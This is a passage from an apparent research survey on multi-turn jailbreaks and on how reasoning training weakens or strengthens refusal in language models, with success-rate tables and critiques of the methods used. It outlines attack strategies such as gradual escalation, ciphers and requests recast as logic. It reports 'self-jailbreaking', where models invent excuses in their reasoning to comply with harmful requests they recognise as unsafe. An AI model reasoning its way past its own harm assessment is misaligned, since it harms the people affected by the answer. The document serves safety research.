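If organisation matters more than length, some turns should contribute much more than others. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by deleting one earlier exchange at a time, leaving the attacker's final message unchanged, and having the target answer it again. In the wedding example, this would mean deleting the exchange about Rosa and seeing whether the model could still complete the seating plan.

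In successful attacks, deleting an exchange made the final answer safe 47.1% of the time. The other 52.9% of deletions did not change the outcome, so more than half of the earlier exchanges seem to have been redundant. In failed attacks, 94.1% of deletions had no effect, and 5.9% made the attack succeed.

Some of these changes could be due to chance, because the target may write a different answer even with the same history. If a final message succeeded 80% of the time with or without the earlier turns, the test would still label about 20% of those turns critical. Regenerating answers with the full history would show how much of the 47.1% is due to chance. The test can also miss turns that substitute for each other, since deleting either one leaves the other in place.

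In successful conversations, the attacker's messages were mostly harmless at first and became more harmful later. In failed ones, the attacker tended either to reveal the aim too early or to stay harmless for too long. Attacks on Qwen 2.5 7B could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, but attacks on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, rarely did.

He and colleagues then used their labels to train Qwen 2.5 7B to resist such attacks. Training on the final, openly harmful turns reduced the average success rate of three multi-turn attacks to 9.6%. Adding the critical earlier turns reduced it only to 9.0%. Teaching a model to refuse at an earlier turn can therefore add little protection, even when that turn is important to the attack.

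*PsychJail* (2026) studied persuasion on four target models and found that storytelling and appeals to logic were the most effective tactics on all four. It also found that the opening turn largely determines the outcome. He and colleagues found more critical exchanges later in their conversations than would be expected if openings were as decisive there. The attacks differ enough to explain this, because a persuasive story can set the terms of a conversation immediately, while a plan built from partial answers needs several of them.

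All these success rates depend on how much searching the attacker may do and who judges the answers. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, compared five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests. They first ran each attack with its original settings and judge, allowing up to 50 exchanges. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges and counted a success only when three judges agreed:

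| Attack | GPT-4o, original settings | GPT-4o, strict settings | GPT-5, original settings | GPT-5, strict settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |

On GPT-4o, the average fell from 81.2% to 41.8%. Chain of Attack dropped from first to third, while Crescendo rose from fourth to first. The strict rates may be somewhat too low, because a real success doesn't count if even one judge misses it. On GPT-5, no attack exceeded 25.2% under the strict settings.

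RACE wasn't among the five. Ying and colleagues used a language model to judge its success, and nobody knows whether its 92% success rate on DeepSeek-R1 would hold up as well as Crescendo's rate or fall sharply like Foot-in-the-Door's.

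## How reasoning training changes refusal

The RACE jailbreak succeeded more often on GLM-4 9B, an ordinary model, than on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The two models differ in size, developer and safety training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning training. A better test is to compare the same model before and after reasoning training.

The argument that reasoning training makes models more open to recast requests has three premises:

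1. It makes models more willing to comply with harmful requests in general.
2. It makes them better at working out what a recast request asks for.
3. It rewards them for finishing problems, and never for stopping.

Reasoning training would help attackers equally with plain and recast requests if it made models more willing to comply, but mainly with recast requests if it made models better at unpacking problems and more inclined to finish them.

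### Compliance after harmless training

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compared nine open reasoning models, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, to the models they were trained from. The reasoning training covered subjects such as mathematics and code and was not meant to affect safety. When given the StrongREJECT requests in plain language, with no jailbreak, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time and the reasoning models 60% to 95% of the time. For one of the reasoning models, s1.1-7B, 1,000 training examples were enough to produce the change.

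The models could apparently still recognise harm. When Yong and Bach asked them to label each StrongREJECT request as safe or unsafe, the models labelled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe. But StrongREJECT contains only harmful requests, so a model that labelled everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

Yong and Bach had GPT-5 score answers from 1 to 5 and counted any score above 1 as harmful. This threshold is low, because a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail could score 2. They also fixed the chain of thought at 500 tokens. A longer one might have led the models to change course and refuse, or to produce more reasons to comply. None of the nine models was a frontier model, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial systems.

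A later experiment found a much smaller effect in Qwen 2.5 7B, the model from which s1.1-7B was made. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 10,000 reasoning examples. Its rate of harmful answers to 300 plain harmful requests from the HEx-PHI test set rose from 13.3% to 25.3%, and the 3B version's rate rose from 10.0% to 20.3%. By comparison, s1.1-7B answered 80.2% of the StrongREJECT requests. The requests, judges and training examples all differed, so the gap has several possible causes.

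The effect also didn't appear in every model. Zhu and colleagues looked for cases in which safety fell while reasoning ability held steady or improved, and found none in Qwen 2.5 14B, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B. But these criteria also exclude models whose reasoning got worse. Gemma, for instance, had mixed changes in safety and lower scores in competition mathematics. Ministral is a clearer exception because its rate of harmful answers did not rise.

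### Self-jailbreaking

Yong and Bach noticed that many chains of thought contained excuses for answering. They call it self-jailbreaking when a reasoning model's own chain of thought leads it to comply without any trick from the user. The bread model might write that recipes are forbidden, suppose that the user is writing a novel about a bakery, which the user never mentioned, and then give the recipe.

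Depending on the model, between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers came after at least one such excuse, so the excuses can't explain the rest. Yong and Bach searched s1.1's training data and found none of the phrases common in the excuses, such as "maybe the user", so the model probably didn't copy them from its reasoning examples.

To study the excuses, Yong and Bach looked for two directions in the activations of the Qwen model behind s1.1-7B. They gave the model 100 safety-related questions, many of which only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. They ran the questions once with instructions that made it always help and once with instructions that made it always decline. The difference between its average activations in the two cases gave a compliance direction. They found a perceived-harmfulness direction the same way, using instructions that made the model label everything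 harmful or everything harmless.

Yong and Bach then projected the activations of s1.1-7B onto these directions to measure how strongly they pointed each way. At the end of a harmful request, before the chain of thought began, s1.1-7B had a strongly positive compliance score in its later layers, while the original model had a strongly negative one. Part of the change therefore appears before the model has generated any justification for complying.

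One experiment tested the effect of single sentences in 102 hand-labelled cases of self-jailbreaking. In each case, the model regenerated a sentence containing an excuse until GPT-5 no longer classified it as one, while everything before that sentence stayed the same. The original excuses raised the compliance score by an average of 3.1 and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The replacements lowered compliance by only 0.2 and raised perceived harmfulness by only 0.1.

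This is good evidence that the excuses change the model's internal state, but it doesn't show that replacing an excuse would change the final answer. A steering experiment by Yong and Bach comes closer to showing that. After the model wrote an excuse, they added the perceived-harmfulness direction to its activations as it continued writing. Without steering, about 90% of the answers gave at least an outline of what the user wanted, so these cases didn't depend on the lenient threshold. The model refused more often as the steering got stronger. Steering it away from compliance also increased refusals.

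The steering shows that these directions can control the answer, although an artificial push may be much stronger than the effect of one sentence. The level of perceived harmfulness also depends on how researchers calculate the direction. Harmful requests registered as safe when Yong and Bach calculated it from the model's responses, but as strongly harmful when they used the prompts. In the example they examined, perceived harmfulness fell at the excuses with both methods, so the changes are more trustworthy than the levels.

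Zhu and colleagues also found that a model can still recognise harm when its tendency to refuse weakens. They trained one probe to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and another to predict whether the model would refuse. After reasoning training, the harm probe was still 98% accurate, while the refusal probe did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. The model still gave no harmful answer to at least about three quarters of the harmful requests, so their conclusion that it no longer acts on what it recognises is too strong.

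In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested larger models for self-jailbreaking on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, which includes many jailbreak tactics. They divided each chain of thought into identifying a risk, analysing it and choosing a response. One model judged whether the chain of thought had identified the risk, and a safety classifier judged the final answer. In 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's harmful answers, the model had identified the risk and then overridden its own assessment.

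Mao and colleagues use a broader definition than Yong and Bach. Many of their prompts already contained a trick, and they counted cases in which the model decided that adding a warning would make a harmful answer acceptable. These cases made up 57% of DeepSeek-R1's overrides. Excluding them reduces the share of harmful answers from 93.7% to about 40%, within the range Yong and Bach found. Another 2% involved faulty deductions from complicated or contradictory conditions in the prompt, the type of override closest to a recast request. Mao and colleagues showed how reasoning models fail, but they did not compare models before and after reasoning training, so they could not determine whether the training caused the failures.

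### Reasoning data and other fine-tuning

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews research showing that fine-tuning on many kinds of harmless data can weaken refusal. A drop in safety after mathematics training might therefore have little to do with reasoning.

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight open models on mathematics problems and, as a separate control, on the same kind of text with the reasoning removed, so that the models only had to copy earlier information. The rate of harmful answers rose by 5.27 percentage points after training with reasoning and fell by 0.05 points after training without it. Mathematical text alone therefore doesn't seem to weaken refusal.

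The style of reasoning in the training data mattered more than its presence. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini edit worked solutions to include shortcuts, such as confirming a first guess without checking it or following only part of an instruction. Training on these solutions raised the rate of harmful answers in all eight models, by an average of about 15 points. Training on a control version, edited to remove the shortcuts, lowered the rate in five of the eight. The two versions were similar in length, so longer chains of thought can't explain the difference.

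The method of training matters too. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. These are the rates of harmful answers to 1,000 plain requests for models that all started from Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct:

| Model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 9.9% |
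| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 15.7% |
| OpenThinker, fine-tuned on written reasoning | 27.5% |
| s1.1-32B, fine-tuned on written reasoning | 50.3% |

Reinforcement learning seems to weaken refusal much less than fine-tuning does, but it may still weaken it somewhat. Across five test sets, Cho and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised the rate at which models answered harmful requests by 24.8 points on average, while reinforcement learning lowered it by 3.2. They conclude that reinforcement learning keeps safety intact, but the average fell because two of the six training runs started from a mathematics model that already answered 62.6% of these 1,000 requests. Its rate dropped to 52.6% in one run and 38.0% in the other. In the other four runs, the rate on the same requests rose by about 3 points on average.

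Yong and Bach list two models as trained with reinforcement learning alone, and both gave many harmful answers. One, NVIDIA's Nemotron 1.5B, started from a model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so reinforcement learning may not have caused its harmful answers. The other, UniReason 14B, is harder to reconcile with Cho and colleagues' results.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. The comparison covered supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one's answers. In a safety test that included only the distilled and ordinary models, 80% of harmful prompts failed against the ordinary models and 20% failed against the distilled ones.

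Their results on harmless questions complicate the claim that reasoning training makes models more compliant:

| Model | Refused harmless moral questions | Refused questions about events after its training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | 0.5% | 24.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.7% | 77.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.8% | 16.7% |
| Distillation | 32.0% | 8.2% |

All three kinds of reasoning model refused more harmless moral questions than the ordinary models did. Two of the three refused less often when asked about events they couldn't know about, where declining was appropriate. Refusals were therefore less accurate, and the overall refusal rate could rise or fall.

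Kini and colleagues suggest that these problems come from drift, meaning how far a reasoning model's answers have moved from those of the ordinary model. They measured it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

drift = average of log(probability under the reasoning model ÷ probability under the ordinary model)

Drift is averaged over answers written by the reasoning model. On neutral prompts from a test of toxic language, it was about 357 for a distilled model and 346 for one trained with reinforcement learning. Average toxicity rose from 17.7% to 20.3% with distillation, but to 31.4% with reinforcement learning. Drift also adds up over the length of an answer, so a long chain of thought can have high drift even if each word has changed little. Drift may be a useful warning sign, but it doesn't explain why refusal in particular weakens.

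### Unpacking a recast request

Reasoning training improves problem-solving. In Kini and colleagues' comparison, the ordinary models scored 49.8% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, and the reasoning models scored 70.8%. Better problem-solving could help a model work out what the user is asking for in a recast harmful request.

Most of the evidence on how reasoning affects refusal comes from ciphers. *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 struggled to decode new ciphers, while GPT-4o could read them and was therefore exposed to harmful requests written that way. According to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, complex ciphers also reduce answer quality less in more capable models. In *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more vulnerable to heavily encoded requests when its reasoning mode was on.

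All of these experiments compare different models or different settings of one model. None isolates the effect of reasoning training, and newer models may decode better simply because they are larger or have seen more text.

Reasoning training may also have little room to improve how well models understand these requests. In *Same Outcome, Different Evidence*, GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, already understood almost all of the requests written in formal logic. Better reasoning could raise that share by at most a few points, though it might matter more for small models or harder problems. It could also help a model refuse, because a model that recovers the hidden request has a chance to recognise the harm.

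### The reward for finishing

When training rewards only correct answers, a model gets no reward for stopping early, so it might learn to continue even when it should stop.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) gave models harmless mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information and told them to reply "I don't know" if they couldn't find the answer. After standard reinforcement learning, four open models did so at most 2% of the time on 246 such problems.

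Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for saying that they didn't know. After this training, three of the four models did so on 73% to 90% of the test problems, but the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did so on only 1%. The effect also carried over to unanswerable factual questions, although accuracy on ordinary mathematics fell slightly in several tests. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) used a similar reward to teach a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what information was missing.

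A recast harmful request usually has a solution, unlike a problem with missing information, and the model should decline because of what that solution contains. Training that discourages "I don't know" therefore need not discourage refusals of harmful requests. In most of Cho and colleagues' runs, reinforcement learning on mathematics changed the rate of harmful answers only slightly, which suggests that such training often leaves these refusals in place.

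They also offer a mathematical argument for why safety might survive. They treat an answer as following one of several possible paths, and show that the training ideally changes the probability of each path as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(chance of success ÷ β)

Here β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. If a path's chance of success is unrelated to its safety, the share of safe answers stays the same.

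Solving a recast harmful request produces the harmful content, so success and safety conflict. Suppose a model refuses such a request 95% of the time and solves it 5% of the time. If solving earned a reward of 1, refusing earned 0 and β were 0.5, training would make the model solve it about 28% of the time. In practice, the training problems are harmless, so the model is never rewarded for solving a harmful one. The proof covers each request separately, so it doesn't establish whether a habit learned on harmless problems spreads to harmful ones.

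The premise that training rewards models for finishing tasks is therefore the least supported of the three. Researchers have at least used disguised harmful text to test whether models can unpack requests, but the evidence that models have a habit of finishing tasks comes from harmless questions.

### Repair with safety examples

Adding a few safety examples to the training data can limit how much reasoning training weakens refusal. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from the original Qwen model, adding 50 safety examples to its 1,000 reasoning examples. In each one, the model identifies in its chain of thought the safety policy that a harmful request breaks, then refuses. The rate of harmful answers to plain requests fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss of performance on two reasoning tests. The same method reduced the rate from 81.7% to 8.1% for a Llama model.

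The retrained Qwen model still made excuses. About 37% of its safe answers followed a chain of thought that contained self-jailbreaking, but its compliance score was lower, and it refused anyway. It also resisted several jailbreaks much better than the version without safety examples:

| Requests | s1.1-7B | With 50 safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80.2% | 4.9% |
| With an adaptive attack | 85.4% | 14.3% |
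| Reworded in the past tense | 88.6% | 16.8% |
| With the start of the answer supplied | 92.1% | 14.6% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% |

The comparison leaves out the original Qwen model, so it can't show whether the repair restored all the resistance that reasoning training had removed. More examples of the same kind may not help much against jailbreaks. WildJailbreak prompts succeeded 24.6% of the time against the repaired Llama model, compared with 21.4% for a model trained on the full set of 1,000 safety examples. Yong and Bach conclude that safety training needs to include jailbreaks as well as plain harmful requests.

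Another repair also preserved most reasoning ability. Mao and colleagues rewrote the steps in which models overrode their own safety assessments, and used the corrected chains of thought as training data. For Qwen3 32B, this reduced the average rate of harmful answers on five tests from 39.8% to 6.1%, while average reasoning accuracy fell by less than one point. But they started from 15,000 harmful requests, compared with Yong and Bach's 50.

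Zhu and colleagues used no safety examples in the training mix. Instead, they penalised changes along a direction that separates refusal from compliance:

training loss = error on the reasoning examples + weight × average squared movement along the safety direction

They calculated this direction beforehand from 520 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a compliant answer. The penalty brought harmful answers down to 10.0% for the 3B model and 11.3% for the 7B, close to their rates before reasoning training. Scores on a test of graduate-level science were 3.8 and 2.0 points lower than before training.

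These repairs are good evidence that a model can learn to reason without losing its ability to refuse, and that the loss comes largely from the mix of training data, though they don't show that reasoning data are harmless on their own. They also make it risky to assume that the rates of 60% to 95% apply to commercial models, whose developers usually include safety data in training.

### The missing test on recast requests

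No published experiment seems to have trained the same model with and without reasoning data and then tested both versions on requests recast as mathematics or logic. The before-and-after comparisons above mainly used plain requests, and Yong and Bach tested other kinds of jailbreaks.

In *Weakest Link in the Chain*, Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025) tested three pairs of reasoning and ordinary models on 35 sets of attack prompts. On average, attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time on the reasoning models and 45.5% on the ordinary ones, but the difference depended heavily on the attack. TAP, which searches for a working prompt, succeeded 63.0% of the time on reasoning models and 30.8% on ordinary ones. But prompts designed to produce malicious web code succeeded 4.4% of the time on reasoning models and 33.1% on ordinary ones.

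Even the TAP result wasn't consistent across model pairs. The success rate rose from 3.7% on DeepSeek-V3 to 81.5% on DeepSeek-R1, but fell from 48.1% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 25.9% on NVIDIA's reasoning model. All the TAP rates are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that each was calculated from only 27 answers. The pairs also weren't closely matched, since NVIDIA's model has 49 billion parameters to Llama's 70 billion, and the non-reasoning Qwen model was specialized for coding. None of the attacks recast requests as mathematics or logic.

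A proper test would train three copies of the same model: one on reasoning examples, one on a similar amount of harmless text without reasoning, and one on reasoning examples plus a few safety examples. Researchers would then send all three the same harmful requests in plain and recast form, along with harmless problems in the same notation to check for over-refusal.

The result might be more complicated than an increase in the success of recast requests. In Yong and Bach's test, the three attacks on StrongREJECT requests added only 5 to 12 percentage points to the success rate on s1.1-7B, because the model already answered 80.2% of the plain requests. An attacker has little reason to recast a request that already works. The copy with safety examples would be more informative. If it refused plain requests but answered recast ones more often than the original model did, reasoning training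 would have created a weakness that tests on plain requests can't detect.

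## Whether thinking before answering helps a model notice

Reasoning training can weaken refusal, but it also lets a model work on a problem before it commits to an answer. Suppose the bread model receives a proof whose solution is a recipe. An ordinary model has to start answering at once, while a reasoning model could first solve the problem in its chain of thought, see flour, water and an oven in the solution, and decline. The cleanest test is to take a model that already reasons and change only how much it thinks.

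### The hopeful case

OpenAI made the case for thinking in December 2024, when it explained how it had trained its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes jailbreaks partly to models having to respond instantly, and partly to their having to work out the safety rules from labelled examples that never state them. Deliberative alignment teaches the rules directly:

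1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It puts the relevant safety policy in the system prompt, collects answers whose chains of thought refer to the policy, and then removes the policy from the prompts.
3. It fine-tunes the model on these examples, so that the model learns to recall the policy and reason about it unaided.
4. It uses reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with a reward model that has access to the policy.

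In OpenAI's main example, a user sent o1 a request for illicit advice in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. o1 decoded the message in its chain of thought, identified the attempt to trick it, applied the policy and refused. OpenAI also reported that o1 resisted the StrongREJECT jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests.

A harmful request hidden in a cipher is relatively easy to notice, because decoding it restores the plain request. In *Same Outcome, Different Evidence*, GPT-4o resisted a similar cipher even without a chain of thought. o1 and GPT-4o also differ in both reasoning training and safety training, so it's impossible to tell from their scores how much the thinking contributed.

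*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested the method on six small open models, trained on safety reasoning written by seven teacher models. The small models learned to write such reasoning but sometimes gave harmful answers after it. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, more than half the answers were safe for many of the requests that had failed on a single attempt. The models' activations for unsafe answers were also closer to those of the original models, before safety training. Choosing the answer whose activations were furthest from the original model's cut the attack success rate by about 28% to 35% on three tests. These models had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters and learned from other models' reasoning, whereas OpenAI's learned from their own, so o1 may have learned the policies more thoroughly.

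### Giving the same model more time

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini could think. They gave the models arithmetic problems along with text the models were told to ignore. An attacker controlled that text and tried, for example, to make the model answer 42. The attacker's success rate usually fell towards zero as the models thought for longer.

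More thinking also helped against known jailbreaks. Zaremba and colleagues combined 35 of them with 60 harmful requests and scored the worst 10% of the answers to each request. The scores improved almost steadily with more thinking. In a separate test, 40 people tried to break o1-preview without knowing how much it was thinking. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five thinking levels and 22.6 at the highest, although the averages for the three levels in between were all close to 16.

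The benefit largely disappeared when an attacker could reword the request freely. A program built on a smaller reasoning model had up to 25 attempts to find a wording that worked, and it consistently needed only a few, however long the target thought. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the scoring. The program often removed the harmful intent, so the target could answer the new question without breaking any policy, and the judge still counted the answer as relevant to the original request. If someone turned the bread request into a general question about how heat changes dough, the model couldn't recover the original intent by thinking longer, though it might still find that intent in a recast request that kept its meaning.

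In one of the arithmetic attacks, the attacker wanted the model to give the correct answer multiplied by seven. The attack failed when the model had very little time to think, succeeded more often with a little more, and failed again with more still. Zaremba and colleagues think the model needed some thinking just to follow the attacker's pattern. A harmful request set as a proof might work the same way, with a short chain of thought enough to solve the problem and a longer one needed to recognise what the solution is for. Even with more thinking, the model may not recognise this.

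In tests on open models, longer thinking made no clear difference to how often they refused harmful requests. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) varied the chain of thought from 100 to 16,000 tokens by cutting it short or prompting the model to continue. With more thinking, QwQ 32B went from ignoring instructions hidden in a document about 35% of the time to about 75%, but Qwen3 8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every length. Wu and colleagues suggest that extra thinking helps less with harmful requests because it is often less clear whether a request is harmful, whereas the prompt in the document test gave the model an explicit rule about which instructions to ignore.

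Raising the "reasoning effort" setting on newer models hasn't been a dependable defense in tests either. In *Strong but Brittle* (2025), two attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time on OpenAI's gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort. Zhao and colleagues, whose attack puts a long puzzle in front of the harmful request, found that more effort didn't reliably protect GPT-5-mini.

To explain the mixed results, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that extra thinking helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data, because a model can't apply a rule to an input it can't interpret. They tested this on models that read images, using pictures altered to force a particular output. An instruction to ignore text in the picture made the attack much harder on a model trained extensively on altered pictures, had almost no effect on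 one with less of this training, and didn't protect one with none.

By this reasoning, thinking should help more against jailbreaks written in formal logic than against those that use distorted images, because models read logic well. But understanding a formula and knowing how to apply a safety rule to it are different abilities, and the image experiments don't test them separately.

Solving the problem first and judging it afterwards also has a cost if the user can read the chain of thought. Wu and colleagues express the risk as a lower bound:

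chance that the chain contains harmful material ≥ 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

Here L is the number of tokens and p is the smallest chance that any one token is harmful, given the text before it. If p were 1 in 10,000, the bound would be 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues judged the chains of thought instead of the final answers, safety on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as thinking got longer. If a model worked out the bread recipe in its chain of thought and then refused, the user could still read the recipe unless the developer hid the chain of thought.

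### What the first token predicts

Ri and colleagues studied whether refusal in reasoning models is determined during their thinking or before it. They tested four open models (Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B Think, Phi-4 Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b) on 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them from WildJailbreak, and 6,750 harmless prompts, many of which looked harmful. Four safety classifiers voted on whether each final answer was a refusal.

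The researchers recorded each model's activations at the first token of its chain of thought. They trained a probe to predict from these activations whether the final answer would be a refusal, and tested it on prompts not used in training. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt gets a higher refusal score than a randomly chosen answered one. It scored between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its yes-or-no predictions were right 76% to 88% of the time, with refused and answered prompts weighted equally.

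A second probe, which was given only the first word of the chain of thought, did little better than chance, so the information was in the activations rather than in the opening word. Ri and colleagues found that the signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end, before the model had written anything.

This doesn't prove that the model had already decided. Some prompts are easier to refuse than others, and the probe may have detected whatever makes them easy. A third probe that predicted refusal from the wording of the prompt would show how much of the accuracy comes from the prompt. Ri and colleagues also point out that an early decision isn't necessarily a failure, since an obviously harmful request needs no deliberation.

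Recast requests may be the exception. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a detector that looks for harmful intent in a model's activations as the model reads a prompt, and reports that the signal is present in Qwen3 8B before thinking begins. It also warns that the detector would miss a prompt whose harm becomes apparent only after several steps of deduction, which could include a set-theory problem with unexplained letters. The harm in LogiBreak's formulas could be detectable earlier because their predicates are readable words.

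### What the rest of the thinking changes

Ri and colleagues' prefix test measured how early the outcome becomes fixed. For each prompt, a model wrote eight chains of thought. The researchers cut each one off after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its length, or left it whole, and had the model write eight final answers from that point. They then calculated how much the eight answers disagreed:

variance = 4 × share of refusals × (1 − share of refusals)

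The variance is 0 if all eight answers are refusals or none are, about 0.44 if one differs from the rest, and 1 if they split evenly. After 20% of the thinking, the average variance was below 0.2 for every model, so the answers must have been unanimous in most cases. The average fell further as the models thought for longer.

The formula compares answers that share the same opening of the chain of thought, not those answers with the ones that follow the full chain. It therefore can't rule out that a model complies every time after 20% of its thinking and refuses every time at the end. Another test suggests this is uncommon. Ri and colleagues collected 32 answers to each prompt with thinking and 32 without, and labelled the prompt by the majority in each set. Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same label with and without thinking, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were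 harmful.

Where labels changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Thinking made Qwen3, Olmo and Phi-4 comply more with both, and made gpt-oss-20b refuse more of both. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 harmful requests and 20 of 100 harmless ones without thinking, but 40 and 10 with thinking. Thinking has made the model more helpful and less safe, but no better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

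The text of a chain of thought can give a misleading impression of how a model decides whether to refuse. Ri and colleagues looked for points where the reasoning switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, and found at least one in 15% to 34% of chains. For each switch, they compared 100 final answers generated from just before it with 100 generated from just after. Between 71% and 92% of the switches made no statistically significant difference to the answers. The rest usually moved the answers in the same direction as the reasoning, so some of the deliberation did affect the outcome.

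Adding safety reminders to the chain of thought didn't make the models better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. On Olmo, three methods of adding them reduced compliance with harmful prompts from 70.6% to 30.7–38.0%, but also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 21.2% to 43.5–49.1%.

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result with models that handle images as well as text. A separate model monitored the reasoning and inserted a short reminder only when a step looked unsafe. For one model, this cut the attack success rate from 63.3% to 5.7%. Reminders in the first one to three steps were usually enough, which fits the finding that the outcome is fixed early. Accuracy on a visual mathematics test hardly changed, but the test can't detect over-refusal because its questions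 don't look harmful.

### Thinking switched on and off

Other researchers found that thinking made models less safe, though by very different amounts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, tested thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3 8B and of Pangu 7B, a Huawei model, on AdvBench:

| Model | Requests | Safe answers without thinking | Safe answers with thinking |
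|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Plain | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | With a jailbreak | 75.6% | 52.0% |
| Pangu 7B | Plain | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Pangu 7B | With a jailbreak | 84.3% | 42.1% |

The thinking version of Pangu refused 86.2% of plain requests, yet only 75.0% of its answers counted as safe, so at least 11% must have been labelled as both refusals and unsafe. That could happen if the judge read harmful material in the chain of thought, or if it made mistakes. The gap for Qwen3 depends on the system prompt. When Wang and colleagues told both versions that they were safe and harmless assistants, the rates under jailbreaks rose to 98.8% without thinking and 90.8% with it. The six jailbreaks included role play, poems and instructions not to refuse, but none recast requests as mathematical, logical or planning problems.

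Mao and colleagues found smaller differences when they switched thinking on in three Qwen3 models and gave them 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts. The share of harmful answers rose from 35.4% to 41.4% for the 8B model, from 32.3% to 35.6% for the 14B and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32B.

Ri and colleagues reported that Qwen3 8B complied with 85.7% of their WildJailbreak prompts, about twice the rate Mao and colleagues found with thinking on. The prompts may have differed, but the main reason is probably that Ri and colleagues counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance, even a harmless answer from a model that had noticed the danger. Their experiments therefore measure how thinking affects refusal and could miss improvements in the answers themselves.

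Switching thinking off may not remove it completely. According to *Path-Lock Expert* (2026), released models with both modes still produce some long, reflective text in non-thinking mode, so that mode behaves like a weaker form of thinking. If so, comparisons between the two modes understate the effect of thinking, whether it helps or harms.

### Noticing without refusing

All these tests measure the final answer, so they can't separate a model that fails to notice the harm from one that notices and answers anyway. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested noticing more directly. It asked models from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families only to classify prompts as attacks or not, and scored them by F1, which falls when a model misses attacks or raises false alarms. Every model scored higher without thinking. But the Gemini and Claude models could use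 only 1,024 thinking tokens and the GPT models ran at low effort, which might be too little to work through a difficult problem.

*HauntAttack* (2025) gives an example of the opposite failure, in which the model notices the harm but continues. The example is a mathematics problem that can't be solved without working through a harmful task. Grok 3's chain of thought included a remark that the task sounded dangerous and illegal, but the model went along with it for the sake of the exercise and produced the harmful steps while calculating the answer. One case can't show how often this happens, but it resembles self-jailbreaking, with the exercise as the excuse. Longer thinking would help such a model only if it changed how the model acted on what it had noticed.

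### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 on formal logic

The nearest test on recast requests comes from Peng and colleagues' experiments with formal logic, which included DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from the same base. These are the attack success rates on 100 requests:

| Judge and attempts | V3, plain | R1, plain | V3, logic | R1, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
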